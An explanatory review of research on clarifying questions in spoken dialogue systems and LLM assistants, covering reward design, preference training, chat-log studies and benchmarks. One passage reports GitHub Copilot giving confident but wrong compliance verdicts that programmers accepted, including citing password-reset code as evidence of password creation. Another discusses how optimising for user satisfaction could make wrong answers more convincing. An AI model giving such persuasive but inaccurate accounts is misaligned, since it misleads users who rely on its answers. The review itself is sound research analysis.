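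The positive weight on rejections is surprising, since these prompts make callers repeat themselves. Perhaps callers would rather hear that the system didn't understand than have it act on a mistake. But Walker also used rejections to calculate the recognition score, so the two measures overlap and the sign of either weight is hard to interpret alone. The formula has no term for confirmations, so they raise predicted satisfaction if they improve recognition or completion, and the extra turns don't lower it. This fits poorly with earlier studies that Walker cites, in which having to confirm every utterance made callers less satisfied without necessarily helping them finish.

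ELVIS had chosen its strategies at random during these calls, and Walker used the formula's score for each call as the reward for learning which strategies were best. The learned policy asked for one item at a time ("Which sender?") instead of waiting for the caller to say everything at once. In the training calls, callers who were asked this way took more turns (21.5 against 17.0) but were more satisfied (28.9 against 25.0), and the system recognised their speech better. But when a caller wanted a summary, choosing a format for them worked better than asking "Summarize by subject, by sender, or both?" Questions therefore helped callers when they made speech easier to recognise, but made calls worse when the system could have used a sensible default.

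Six new callers then tried the learned policy in 18 calls. Average satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7, although callers took 25.8 turns per call instead of 20.0. The size of the improvement is uncertain with so few people, but the result is some evidence that people who judge a whole call don't automatically punish a longer one.

### NJFun learns when to confirm

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) studied confirmations directly. Its system, NJFun, suggested things to do in New Jersey and needed to know the type of activity, the place and the time of day. One task was to find a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning.

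The researchers summarised the state of a call with seven features, including which detail the system was working on, the speech recogniser's confidence score, and whether there had been trouble earlier. This gave 62 possible states, and in 42 of them the system had two options. In 12 of those 42 states it chose between a more open prompt and a narrower one, and in the other 30 it chose whether to confirm a detail or move on. These choices allow 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, different policies.

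The reward came once, at the end of the call. It was +1 if NJFun searched its database with exactly the three details in the task, and −1 otherwise. Callers also rated each call, but the researchers didn't train on those ratings. To share the final reward among the turns, they calculated the value Q of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, which is zero until the call ends. The sum is over the possible next states s′, each weighted by how often it followed in the recorded calls, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. So the value of confirming is the average value of the states it leads to, assuming the system makes the best choices from then on.

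For training, 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls in which NJFun chose at random between its two options. The policy it learned starts with "How may I help you?" and uses more directive prompts if that fails. It confirms mainly when the recogniser's confidence is low. It skips confirming the activity only at the highest confidence level, but sometimes skips confirming the place and time at lower levels. Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to a version that followed this policy.

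| Measure | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
| Details right, out of 3 (half a point for a blank) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Caller's verdict, from −1 (bad) to 1 (good) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Would use it regularly, from 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

NJFun improved on the measure the researchers had rewarded, though the main result just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance and callers were no happier. The gain came entirely from the last four of each caller's six tasks, where completion rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two, completion fell from 66% to 55%, a drop that could be due to chance. The policy may suit people who already know what to say to an open greeting.

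Singh and colleagues also estimated how simpler policies would have scored on the reward's scale from −1 to 1. With open prompts, always confirming scored 0.32 and never confirming 0.06. With narrow prompts, the scores were 0.01 and 0.09. Confirmation apparently helped a lot after an open question, when there was more to misrecognise, and not at all after a narrow one. Direct averages over the matching training calls show the same pattern, but each covers only 5 to 15 calls.

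NJFun's reward did not depend on the length of the call, so there was no penalty for the extra turn a confirmation took. NJFun still learned to skip some confirmations, although an ideal assistant never does worse by asking a question that carries no penalty. One possible reason is that the speech recogniser could get the caller's "yes" or "no" wrong. Another is that some states came up in fewer than ten training calls, too few to show reliably which option was better.

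### A price for each turn and a bonus for success

Later researchers commonly used a reward with a fixed penalty for every turn and a bonus for completing the task, typically −1 per turn and +20 for success. The ratio of the two numbers determines how many questions the system should ask.

Suppose a caller to a system like NJFun has given all three details, and the system is 90% sure of the activity, 80% sure of the place and 60% sure of the time. Assume these chances are independent, and a confirmation takes one extra turn and always ends with the right detail. If the system confirms nothing, all three details are right 43% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6). Confirming the time raises this to 72%, also confirming the place raises it to 90%, and confirming everything raises it to 100%. If the reward is B for success minus 1 for each turn, the first question adds 0.288B to the expected reward,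 the second 0.18B and the third 0.1B, before subtracting the extra turns. The system should keep asking as long as the next question adds more than the 1 subtracted for its turn.

| Bonus for success, with a penalty of 1 per turn | Best number of confirmations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 43% |
| 5 | 1 | 72% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% |
| 20 | 3 | 100% |

The recogniser and the caller are the same in every row. Raising the bonus from 3 to 20 turns a system that never checks into one that checks everything, and a developer can choose either number without data from callers. Developers who penalise present-day assistants for asking questions face the same choice.

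PARADISE was in effect an attempt to estimate from ratings how much a longer call lowers satisfaction, but different studies produced different estimates. Length dropped out of the formula for ELVIS, but elapsed time had a weight of −0.23 in Hajdinjak and Mihelič's study of a spoken weather service, *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006).

### Questions can take the blame for the trouble they fix

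Hajdinjak and Mihelič also found a weight of −0.30 on the share of the system's moves that checked something said earlier. This weight shows how satisfaction varies with checking when the other measures in the formula, including task success, stay the same. If a check helps the caller by preventing a mistake, that benefit shows up under success, and the weight on checking reflects mostly the nuisance. The negative weight therefore doesn't show that the service should have checked less. Checks also had few mistakes to prevent in this experiment, because a person listened in and did the speech understanding for the system; average κ was 0.98.

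In a companion experiment where a person also decided what the system should say, the share of checks did not significantly predict the ratings most relevant to dialogue management, perhaps because people are better at choosing when to check. But the two experiments' final formulas for those ratings had no significant predictors in common, so the experiments may have differed in some other way.

Trouble on the phone line causes a more serious problem, because it makes callers unhappy and also makes the system ask more questions. The 200 calls below are invented and rated on ELVIS's scale from 8 to 40.

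| | Calls with a confirmation | Average rating | Calls without | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line | 10 | 29 | 90 | 30 |
| Noisy line | 80 | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| All calls | 90 | 22.8 | 110 | 27.8 |

A confirmation raises the rating by 4 points on a noisy line and lowers it by 1 point on a clear line. Overall, calls with a confirmation are rated 5 points lower than calls without one, because most of them are on noisy lines. A developer who looked only at the overall ratings would remove the confirmations and make callers less satisfied on average.

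In one real call to NJFun, for example, the caller asked for a historic site in Stanhope, and the recogniser's output included the word "zoo". NJFun asked, "Did you say you are interested in going to a zoo?", and the caller said no, so the question caught an error. The same output also contained "stanhope", but the system never registered the town as the location. After two more confirmations and several other prompts, it offered 11 historic sites from all over New Jersey, and the caller rated the call "bad". If training spread that rating evenly over the turns, the useful question would be penalised as much as the failure to register the town.

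A regression can adjust for measured noise, but correlated measures make its weights unstable. In Walker and colleagues' invented data, the number of utterances and the number of repairs had a correlation of 0.91. Choosing at random whether to confirm, as NJFun did, is a better solution. Bad lines were then no more likely to get confirmations than good ones in the same state, so a difference in completion could be attributed to the confirmation. ELVIS also chose its strategies at random, so the comparison between them was fair, but the weights in its reward still reflected correlations.

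### From three known details to open-ended chat

NJFun had a fixed set of details to collect, consisting of one of nine types of activity, a place from a list and one of three times of day. Its confirmations checked whether the system had heard the caller's words correctly, whereas a clarifying question in chat usually asks what the user meant, and the assistant may not know which details matter. The researchers had also written the tasks, so they could check each search against the right answer. Ordinary chat requests have no such answer key. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), more sophisticated chatbots are too complex for PARADISE to assess well, and it is now used much less.

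Without a key, evaluators have to rely on the user's own sense of success, as in the formula for ELVIS. Walker chose callers' reports of completion over an objective check because earlier results suggested that these reports predicted satisfaction better. That is reasonable for predicting ratings, but a caller who unknowingly leaves with the wrong phone number counts as a success.

Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, found a similar gap when they applied PARADISE to a current coding assistant. Programmers used GitHub Copilot to judge whether a medical records system met requirements drawn from US health privacy law. They agreed with Copilot's answers 91% to 94% of the time, but its verdicts matched those of experts poorly, with an F1 score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, Copilot cited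 code for resetting passwords as evidence that the system had procedures for creating them, and the programmer strongly agreed.

Task success did not significantly predict these users' satisfaction. Long replies lowered it and proactive turns raised it. The researchers warn developers not to train an assistant on the resulting formula, because doing so would make wrong answers more convincing. Checks and clarifications had no significant effect, but the study could easily have missed an effect of ordinary size. The regression started with 21 possible predictors and only 32 conversations, and the full set of 34 conversations contained just 10 clarifications.

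## Next-turn preference data and the assistants trained on it

The callers who rated ELVIS and NJFun did so after the whole call, so they knew how annoying a question was and what it had prevented. Most judges who produce preference data today see a question before anyone has answered it. If they undervalue questions, the replies they choose should contain fewer questions than the replies they reject, and assistants should ask fewer questions after training on those choices. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) checked both predictions in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*.

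### Questions in chosen and rejected replies

The researchers searched for questions in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of next-turn labels that developers use to train open models. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the dispreferred ones. The test statistic implies about 60,000 pairs, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. (The paper also gives 18.35% as the figure for the whole dataset, which is probably a slip.)

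UltraFeedback pairs each preferred reply with a dispreferred one, and a reply containing a question was the preferred one 43% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies a score gap of at least 0.29 in favour of replies without questions. If the questions themselves caused that gap, training to the optimum would divide an assistant's odds of asking by at least 1.3 when β is 1, and by at least 18 when β is 0.1.

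But a reply can lose for reasons unrelated to its question. The search counted every question an assistant wrote, and the researchers didn't count clarifying questions separately. The total would include a character's question in a story, items in a quiz the user requested, and a polite "Would you like to know more?" after a full answer.

The judge, also a language model, scored each reply. UltraFeedback's developers then paired the highest-scoring reply with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, as Lambert explains. The replies came from many models of differing quality. If the weaker models tended to end their replies with "What would you like to do?", questions would be more common among the rejected replies even if the judge didn't penalize them.

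A fairer test would use ambiguous prompts and compare replies of similar quality, only some of which ask clarifying questions. *Diverging Preferences* came closer to this and found that the replies that asked scored lower, but the judge was again a language model.

### Before and after preference training

For the second prediction, Shaikh and colleagues compared models with people using 100 online conversations in which one person offers emotional support to another. A model wrote its own version of each of the supporter's messages, given the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then classified the human and generated messages by whether they contained a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement such as "I see". These are three grounding acts, or moves that establish shared understanding.

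A follow-up question asks for more about something the listener has understood, while a clarifying question checks the understanding itself. One way to tell them apart is to put "O.K." in front of the question. A follow-up still sounds natural ("O.K., are you happy about the new position?"), but a clarifying question sounds odd ("O.K., do you mean the golds?").

The researchers also tested ChatGPT 3.5 on English lessons and on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to give to charity. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely than human ones to contain a grounding act. It never asked a clarifying question in the support or persuasion conversations, and in the lessons it asked one in 0.57% of its messages, compared with 3.77% for the teachers. In one lesson, a student describes leading their class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher checks a guess at what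 the student means by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?", whereas ChatGPT congratulates the student and talks about responsibility.

To find out which stage of training was responsible, the researchers trained Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, first to imitate example conversations and then on UltraFeedback's preferences with DPO. They also tested versions of Llama, a model of the same size, that other researchers had trained on human preferences. Some were trained with DPO and others with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains the assistant against a reward model.

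The table shows how often each model used each act in the support conversations. The last column gives κ, the chance-corrected measure from PARADISE, for how well the timing of the model's clarifying questions matched the human supporter's. The human κ comes from a separate test in which two professionals wrote the next message for the same conversations.

| | Clarifying questions | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Agreement on when to clarify (κ) |
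|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 3.05% | 27.9% | 12.9% | 0.48 |
| Mistral after imitation | 0.47% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.12 |
| Mistral after DPO | 0.93% | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.10 |
| Llama before both stages | 3.01% | 15.6% | 15.3% | 0.14 |
| Llama after imitation | 2.24% | 15.2% | 16.7% | 0.14 |
| Llama after DPO | 2.11% | 11.2% | 16.1% | 0.05 |
| Llama after PPO | 2.58% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 0.07 |

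As Mistral's DPO training went on, its agreement with the human supporters fell for all three acts. For clarifying questions, the correlation between training steps and agreement was −0.78, which indicates a fairly steady decline but doesn't measure its size. In the table, κ falls only from 0.12 to 0.10, and the 95% intervals (±0.16 and ±0.13) are far wider than that change. The researchers also started DPO from the imitation-trained version with the best agreement, so part of any initial drop could have occurred because that version's score was high partly by chance.

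Mistral asked clarifying questions slightly *more* often after DPO, rising from 0.47% to 0.93%, though these intervals overlap too. Each conversation had 22 messages, about half of them from the supporter, so the percentages amount to roughly five clarifying questions before DPO and ten after. Mistral's total use of grounding acts also rose, because it gained more acknowledgements than it lost follow-up questions.

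The Llama results are similarly mixed. Shaikh and colleagues report that grounding acts became on average 12.1% less frequent after DPO and 7.0% less frequent after PPO. Clarifying questions, however, became 15% more frequent after PPO, rising from 2.24% to 2.58%. Agreement on when to ask them fell by more than half with either method.

There is little evidence here that preference training makes assistants ask fewer clarifying questions. There is better evidence that the trained assistants ask fewer follow-up questions, which happened in all three comparisons, and that the timing of their clarifying questions matches the human supporters' less well. But the human supporters' timing is only a rough guide to when to ask a clarifying question. Even the two professionals agreed only moderately, and that estimate is based on just four clarifying questions.

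Much of the shortage also existed before any training on preference data. After imitation alone, Mistral asked clarifying questions in under half a percent of its messages. Llama started at almost exactly the human rate, and imitation lowered its rate by more than DPO did. Only 11.83% of the samples in UltraChat, the conversations Mistral imitated, had questions.

The researchers also told ChatGPT 3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge like a trained therapist, without overdoing it. Its follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, well above the human rate. Clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.16%, but their timing agreed with the humans' slightly less than expected by chance.

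### Why judges of a single turn might undervalue questions

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, describe the problem as a mismatch between two objectives. Let θ be the user's goal, q the request, a₁ and a₂ the assistant's first and second replies, o₁ what the user writes in between, and U the value of the result to the user. Users would be best served by the policy that maximises the average of

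U(θ, q, a₁, o₁, a₂, …)

over users and their goals. Training on next-turn labels instead maximises the average of

U(θ, q, a₁)

over the annotators' prompts, with the annotators' ideas of what θ might be. The second expression stops before o₁, so whatever the user's answer makes possible is missing from it. It also replaces the users with annotators, whose tastes may differ. Herlihy and colleagues mention earlier findings that annotators like longer replies than users do, perhaps because annotators don't have to rely on what they read.

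They add that training data may contain too many clear requests, which need no clarifying question. Real users' requests are less clear. Herlihy and colleagues had a language model classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chat conversations, and it marked more than 23% as missing something important. The model may have been too strict, since one example is a request for places to park near 72nd Street, where a list of garages would probably have been enough.

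To show what judging a single turn misses, the researchers simulated people looking for a film. Each person had up to four requirements, but their opening request might include only some of them. Without special instructions, GPT-4 usually answered directly, even when the request left out nearly everything. The researchers then instructed it to ask up to three questions first. Asking scored nothing on the first turn, because GPT-4 had not yet recommended a film, but its second-turn recommendations met more of the requirements. The gain was largest for the vaguest requests.

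They measured the user's effort by the number of words in a reply, and by this measure questions took the least effort of any kind of first reply. Direct answers to the vaguest requests were the longest, because GPT-4 padded them with explanations and extra films. The measure leaves out the effort of typing an answer and waiting for another reply. The simulated users always answered and never gave up.

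Herlihy and colleagues also built a system that chose between answering, hedging and asking by predicting how well the final films would match the user's requirements. For each new request, it looked up the five most similar earlier requests and picked the type of reply that had led to the best final match. It found better films than plain GPT-4, especially when requests were vague. The researchers could simulate how every type of reply would have turned out, but a log of real conversations contains only the reply the assistant gave.

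The film experiment shows that a question can be worth more than it seems on the first turn. No annotators took part, so the claim that they overlook this value is still a conjecture, as Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge. A direct test would have the same people judge the same openings with and without the turns that follow, and double-turn labels make that comparison possible.

Annotators may also not be the main cause. Models without instruction training already tend to carry out requests, probably because their training text contains so many instructions followed by results. Imitation training can then strengthen the habit, as it seems to have done with Llama.

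Assistants seem to answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification even when they can recognise the ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of ambiguous cases. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask less, although a passage about the Rio Olympics, for example, doesn't reveal which medals a user means.

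Su and Cardie attribute the gap to training that rewards replies annotators find helpful, but they didn't test this either. Most of the models were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so their apparent awareness of ambiguity was partly a tendency to call questions ambiguous. An assistant that acted on those judgements would bother many users who had asked clear questions.

### What happens in real conversations

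In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for these habits in logs of real users' conversations with assistants. The logs came from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers compared these with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the turns.

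| Share of turns | Language-model assistants | Human playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives more than the user reasonably asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User repairs or reformulates a request | 23% | 7% |

The paper's headline comparison is that the assistants were three times less likely to clarify than humans, meaning the chatbots' own users, who clarified in 6% of their turns. In MultiWOZ, where a human played the assistant, that person asked for clarification in 2% of turns, the same rate as the language models. The MultiWOZ tasks were different, so we can't conclude that 2% was enough for the chatbots, but the figure alone isn't evidence that they clarified too little. The classifier is also least reliable on clarifying turns, and its test set contained only seven of them.

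The users' behaviour is better evidence of a problem. About 23% of their turns repaired or reworded an earlier request when they talked to a language model, compared with 7% when they talked to a person. One such repair was "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python". Some users gave up on the conversation and started a new one. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user repairing or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes.

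The 45% of turns in which assistants over-responded are harder to interpret because they don't necessarily involve over-compliance. An answer that covers both readings of the medal question also gives more than the user literally asked for. In one of the paper's examples, a user who wants a story gets a plan for writing one and a sample story, and has to reply, "Just give me the story, nothing else." The user has to read more than a clarifying question would have required, and still has to correct the assistant.

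We also can't work out how often assistants guessed wrong from the repairs in a log, because users who believed a wrong answer didn't correct it. Suppose, for simplicity, that users correct 23% of an assistant's guesses, and that every correction concerns a misread request. If users correct every wrong guess, the assistant guesses right 77% of the time, and with the values from the medal example it should keep guessing. If they correct only half of its wrong guesses, it guesses right 54% of the time and should ask.

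Shaikh and colleagues also found that misunderstandings tend to continue. In WildChat, the chance of a user repairing, rewording or restarting was 12% at the first turn. When a user did one of these at the first turn, the chance at the next turn was 30%. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. This might mean that an early misunderstanding leads to later ones, so that one good question at the start would prevent several corrections.

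But some conversations may be difficult from beginning to end. If a fifth of them had a 40% chance of failure at every turn and the rest had a 5% chance, the overall failure rate would be 12%, and the rate on the turn after a failure would be 28%, even though no failure caused another. Conversations do differ in this way. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, studied more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health, and found more repeated requests and misunderstandings when users were comparing options or doing research than when they were looking up a simple fact.

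### A benchmark built from predicted trouble

Shaikh and colleagues made a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening prompts in WildChat to test newer assistants on the same kinds of requests. It scores only the assistant's first reply. The assistant should ask for clarification on some prompts, add a follow-up question on others, and do neither on the rest.

The seven models tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%. They did the right thing on 96% of the prompts that needed no question, but on only about 2% of the others. They behaved almost exactly like a program that never asks anything, which would have scored 24% because 139 of the 578 test prompts needed no question. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference, since o3-mini scored the same as GPT-4o.

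Whether the models *should* have asked is much less certain. A forecaster determines which response the benchmark counts as correct. It is a version of Llama that the researchers trained to read an opening prompt and predict what the user would do after the reply. If it predicted that the user would clarify something or correct the assistant, a clarifying question counts as correct. The forecaster wasn't very accurate. Given one prompt that led to a particular kind of user turn and one that didn't, it ranked the first higher 61% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

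The researchers reduced the damage by keeping only prompts whose predictions had come true and, of those, only the ones made with the most confidence. Each expected response therefore matches what at least one user did next. But that user was responding to an older OpenAI model, and a better answer might have avoided the trouble without a clarifying question.

One prompt in the benchmark consists of code with no instructions, so almost any assistant would need to ask what the user wants. Another is "What causes tailbone pain?", and the benchmark counts a direct answer as a failure. Many people would rather have a short list of common causes than a clarifying question. A user who adds details after reading such a list would not necessarily have been better off with an earlier question, and may not have known which details were relevant until they saw the list.

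Shaikh and colleagues also used a forecaster to decide when to tell a small Llama model to clarify or follow up. This raised the model's score to 54%, far above the larger models. They trained this forecaster on different conversations from those used to train the forecaster that defined the test, so it hadn't seen the answers. But both forecasters learned from the same kind of data in the same way, so part of the improvement may be agreement between them. The result still shows that a small model can ask questions when told to, so its low score without help wasn't because it couldn't write them.

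### How often assistants asked in 2026

More recent assistants still tend to answer an ambiguous request before asking about it when they haven't been told to watch for ambiguity. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ambiguous factual questions, database queries and requests for charts. A language model played the user, with a fixed list of details the user cared about. It revealed a detail only when the assistant asked about it or got it wrong, and answered any other question with "Please proceed with your best judgment".

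On the factual questions, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Claude made 0.88, while irrelevant or repeated questions were rare. Only about 30% of conversations had none of these problems, which is roughly the most an assistant could achieve by always guessing. The researchers ran a separate conversation for each of 3,649 readings of 1,142 questions, so an assistant that gave one answer to each question could be right at most about 31% of the time. An assistant therefore gets little credit for guessing the reading that most real users would have in mind.

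They also told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it noticed an ambiguity. Separately, they gave it longer instructions, which they had refined by reviewing 600 earlier conversations for mistakes. The table shows the averages per conversation for the factual questions. Irrelevant questions count for more late in a conversation, when less remains to be settled.

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Turns | Conversations with none of these problems |
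|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 32% |
| Ask when a request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.2 | 25% |
| Refined instructions | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.1 | 39% |

Telling GPT-5.4 to ask clarifying questions removed about two thirds of its wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of its conversations, and it often asked again about things it had already raised. The accuracy of its final answers also fell slightly, from 63% to 60%. The same instruction worked better on chart requests, where the share of conversations without problems rose from 20% to 30%. ChatGPT 3.5 had also asked too many follow-up questions when Shaikh and colleagues told it to ask more. The newer model can write good questions, but a simple instruction still doesn't make it good at judging when to stop.

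Asking is more common among agents, which are assistants that carry out long tasks using software tools. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information, and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average around the middle of the task, after they had acted on some assumptions.

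Asking more questions did not always mean asking better ones. In *LHAW* (2026), which tested agents on similar tasks, a model judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. The Gemini models clarified too little in 31% of theirs. The most common fault across all the models was poor wording, especially packing several questions into one.

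Figures from real use are consistent with this. According to the software company Cosmic, Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. The analysis covered 500,000 interactive sessions, according to a figure caption that MarketNews reproduces. We can't compare the 16.4% directly with the 2% from the chat logs, because the tasks are so different and an agent that misreads a complex goal can waste far more work. Anthropic's figure also doesn't measure how many of the questions were necessary.

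There is less evidence about everyday chat. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes assistants as beginning to ask for more context before they recommend products or travel plans, while *Let Me Clarify* (2026) calls clarifying behaviour rare in practice. Both could be right, since an assistant might ask about a holiday budget and still answer the medal question with "121". A new count from chat logs, using the same labels as *Navigating Rifts*, would show how much has changed since that paper.

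Even with such a count, it would be hard to say how much of the change came from preference labels. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and a description of how its developers collected it. Outsiders also don't know how much of the latest models' training uses human labels and how much uses AI labels. Developers can also change how often an assistant asks questions without retraining it. One instruction more than doubled the length of GPT-5.4's conversations, and deployed assistants usually run with instructions that outsiders can't see. Shaikh and colleagues had no access to Microsoft's instructions for Bing Chat, so those instructions may explain some of the behaviour in its logs.

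## Labels given after the user has answered

If judges undervalue a clarifying question because they can't see what it leads to, one remedy is to have them answer it before they decide. Zhang and colleagues built these double-turn labels and trained three models on them. Language models simulated the users, and the requests were short factual questions with known answers. Zhang and colleagues made the labels by checking whether the model's final answers matched the ones the users expected.

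### From several users to one label

The scheme starts with one request and several users who sent it, each expecting a particular answer. The model proposes some clarifying questions and a direct answer. Each user replies to each question according to what they want, and the model then gives that user a final answer. A candidate's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected:

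score = (1/k) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

Here k is the number of users, yᵢ is the answer user i expected, and ŷᵢ is the final answer user i received. The term in brackets is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. A direct answer gives every user the same ŷ.

Take the medal request with two users, one who wants all the medals and one who wants only the golds.

| Candidate | User who wants all medals | User who wants golds | Score |
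|---|---|---|---|
| "121" | Gets 121 (right) | Gets 121 (wrong) | 0.5 |
| "All medals or only gold?" | Replies "all", gets 121 (right) | Replies "gold", gets 46 (right) | 1 |

The clarifying question scores higher, so it becomes the chosen reply in the DPO training pair. If the model had ignored the word "gold" and answered 121 again, both candidates would have scored 0.5, and the direct answer would have won because Zhang and colleagues break ties in its favour. The direct answer would also have won if both users had wanted the total.

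In a poster, Zhang and colleagues work through a case with two possible questions. Three users ask who the highest-paid football player is. Two mean soccer and one means American football.

| Candidate | Users satisfied, next-turn label | Users satisfied, double-turn label |
|---|---|---|
| "Cristiano Ronaldo" | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| "Joe Burrow" | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| "Soccer or American football?" | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
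| "A specific time period?" | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The zeros for next-turn labels illustrate how the researchers think judges behave, which they didn't measure. The last column shows an advantage over rewarding every question. Asking about the time period still leaves the model to guess the sport, so that question satisfies the same two users as answering "Cristiano Ronaldo" and loses the tie-break.

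The tie-break is also the scheme's only penalty for asking. If nine users in ten want all the medals, the question scores 1 and the guess scores 0.9, so the label favours the question. With the earlier values for an answer and a question (0.9 and 0.1), the guess would have scored slightly higher, at 0.81 against 0.80.

The choice of users also favours questions, because the researchers created one simulated user for each distinct answer in the dataset, regardless of how many real people would want that answer. Even if 95% of the people who ask about medals want the total, answering "121" still scores 0.5.

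### Results for three models

Zhang and colleagues first trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to imitate about 8,000 clarifying questions written by GPT-4. Each model then wrote six candidate questions for each new request, and the researchers used DPO to train it towards the ones with better labels. The models always asked a question in this experiment, so the researchers needed the labels only to choose the best one.

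For comparison, the researchers had Starling, a next-turn reward model, rank the same candidates. Starling also learned from preferences, but ones from GPT-4, according to Zhu, Frick and colleagues in *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*.

The test used 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of real search queries. AmbigQA lists one accepted answer for 788 of them and an average of 3.7 for the other 1,172. The F1 score combines precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of accepted answers that it gives. A model that answers the medal question with "121" alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. A model that asks a clarifying question and then satisfies both users gets 1. The table gives average scores multiplied by 100.

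| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, with next-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, with double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels gave the best result for every model, 4 to 6 points above the next-turn reward model. Letting the direct version of Llama 2 give as many answers as the dataset accepted raised its score only from 21.1 to 21.4, so the advantage of asking didn't come just from giving several answers.

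The comparison doesn't test whether next-turn labels punish asking, because Starling never ranked a question against a direct answer. Zhang and colleagues' explanation for why assistants guess therefore remains a conjecture. Starling was still of some use in judging questions. On the ambiguous requests, training on its rankings raised Llama 2's score by 4.1 points over imitation and Gemma's by 2.1, but Llama 3's by only 0.2.

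Starling also lacked the accepted answers, which the double-turn labels relied on. Some of the gap may therefore come from access to those answers, and that part would remain even if Starling had been given the user's reply and the model's final answer. Separating this effect from the effect of seeing the later turns would require giving a next-turn judge the accepted answers as well.

Human judges giving double-turn labels usually wouldn't have that list, so someone who types "gold" and reads "48" may well be satisfied. *RLHS* (2025) proposes delaying the judgement further, until after a simulation of what happens when the user acts on the advice. In a shopping conversation, for example, the judge finds out whether the product meets the user's criteria before rating the assistant.

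### Hints from a user who knows the answer

The scores also rose on questions that had only one accepted answer, where there was supposedly nothing to clarify. For Llama 2, always asking a clarifying question with double-turn training raised F1 on these questions from 25.4 to 38.3. Most of the advantage over the next-turn reward model came from them.

| Gain from double-turn labels over the next-turn reward model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
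|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with one accepted answer | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Ambiguous questions | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

One likely reason is that the simulated user, played by GPT-4, had seen the accepted answer. The researchers told GPT-4 not to reveal it and counted the attempt as a failure if the reply contained it word for word. But a reply can help without containing the whole answer. One question was how many islands the Federated States of Micronesia include. Llama 2 asked which islands the user meant, and the user replied "all the islands and islets that make up the country". The model then answered "607 islands and islets", which matched the accepted answer, while the direct version had answered 600. A real user who didn't know the number would be unlikely to mention islets.

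In another case, the model repeated the user's own question, asking which individual or organization won the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize. The simulated user replied, "The individuals who won". The plural revealed that there was more than one winner, and the model named both Kailash Satyarthi and Malala Yousafzai. Without the hint, it had named only Satyarthi. A real person would probably be annoyed to be asked their own question.

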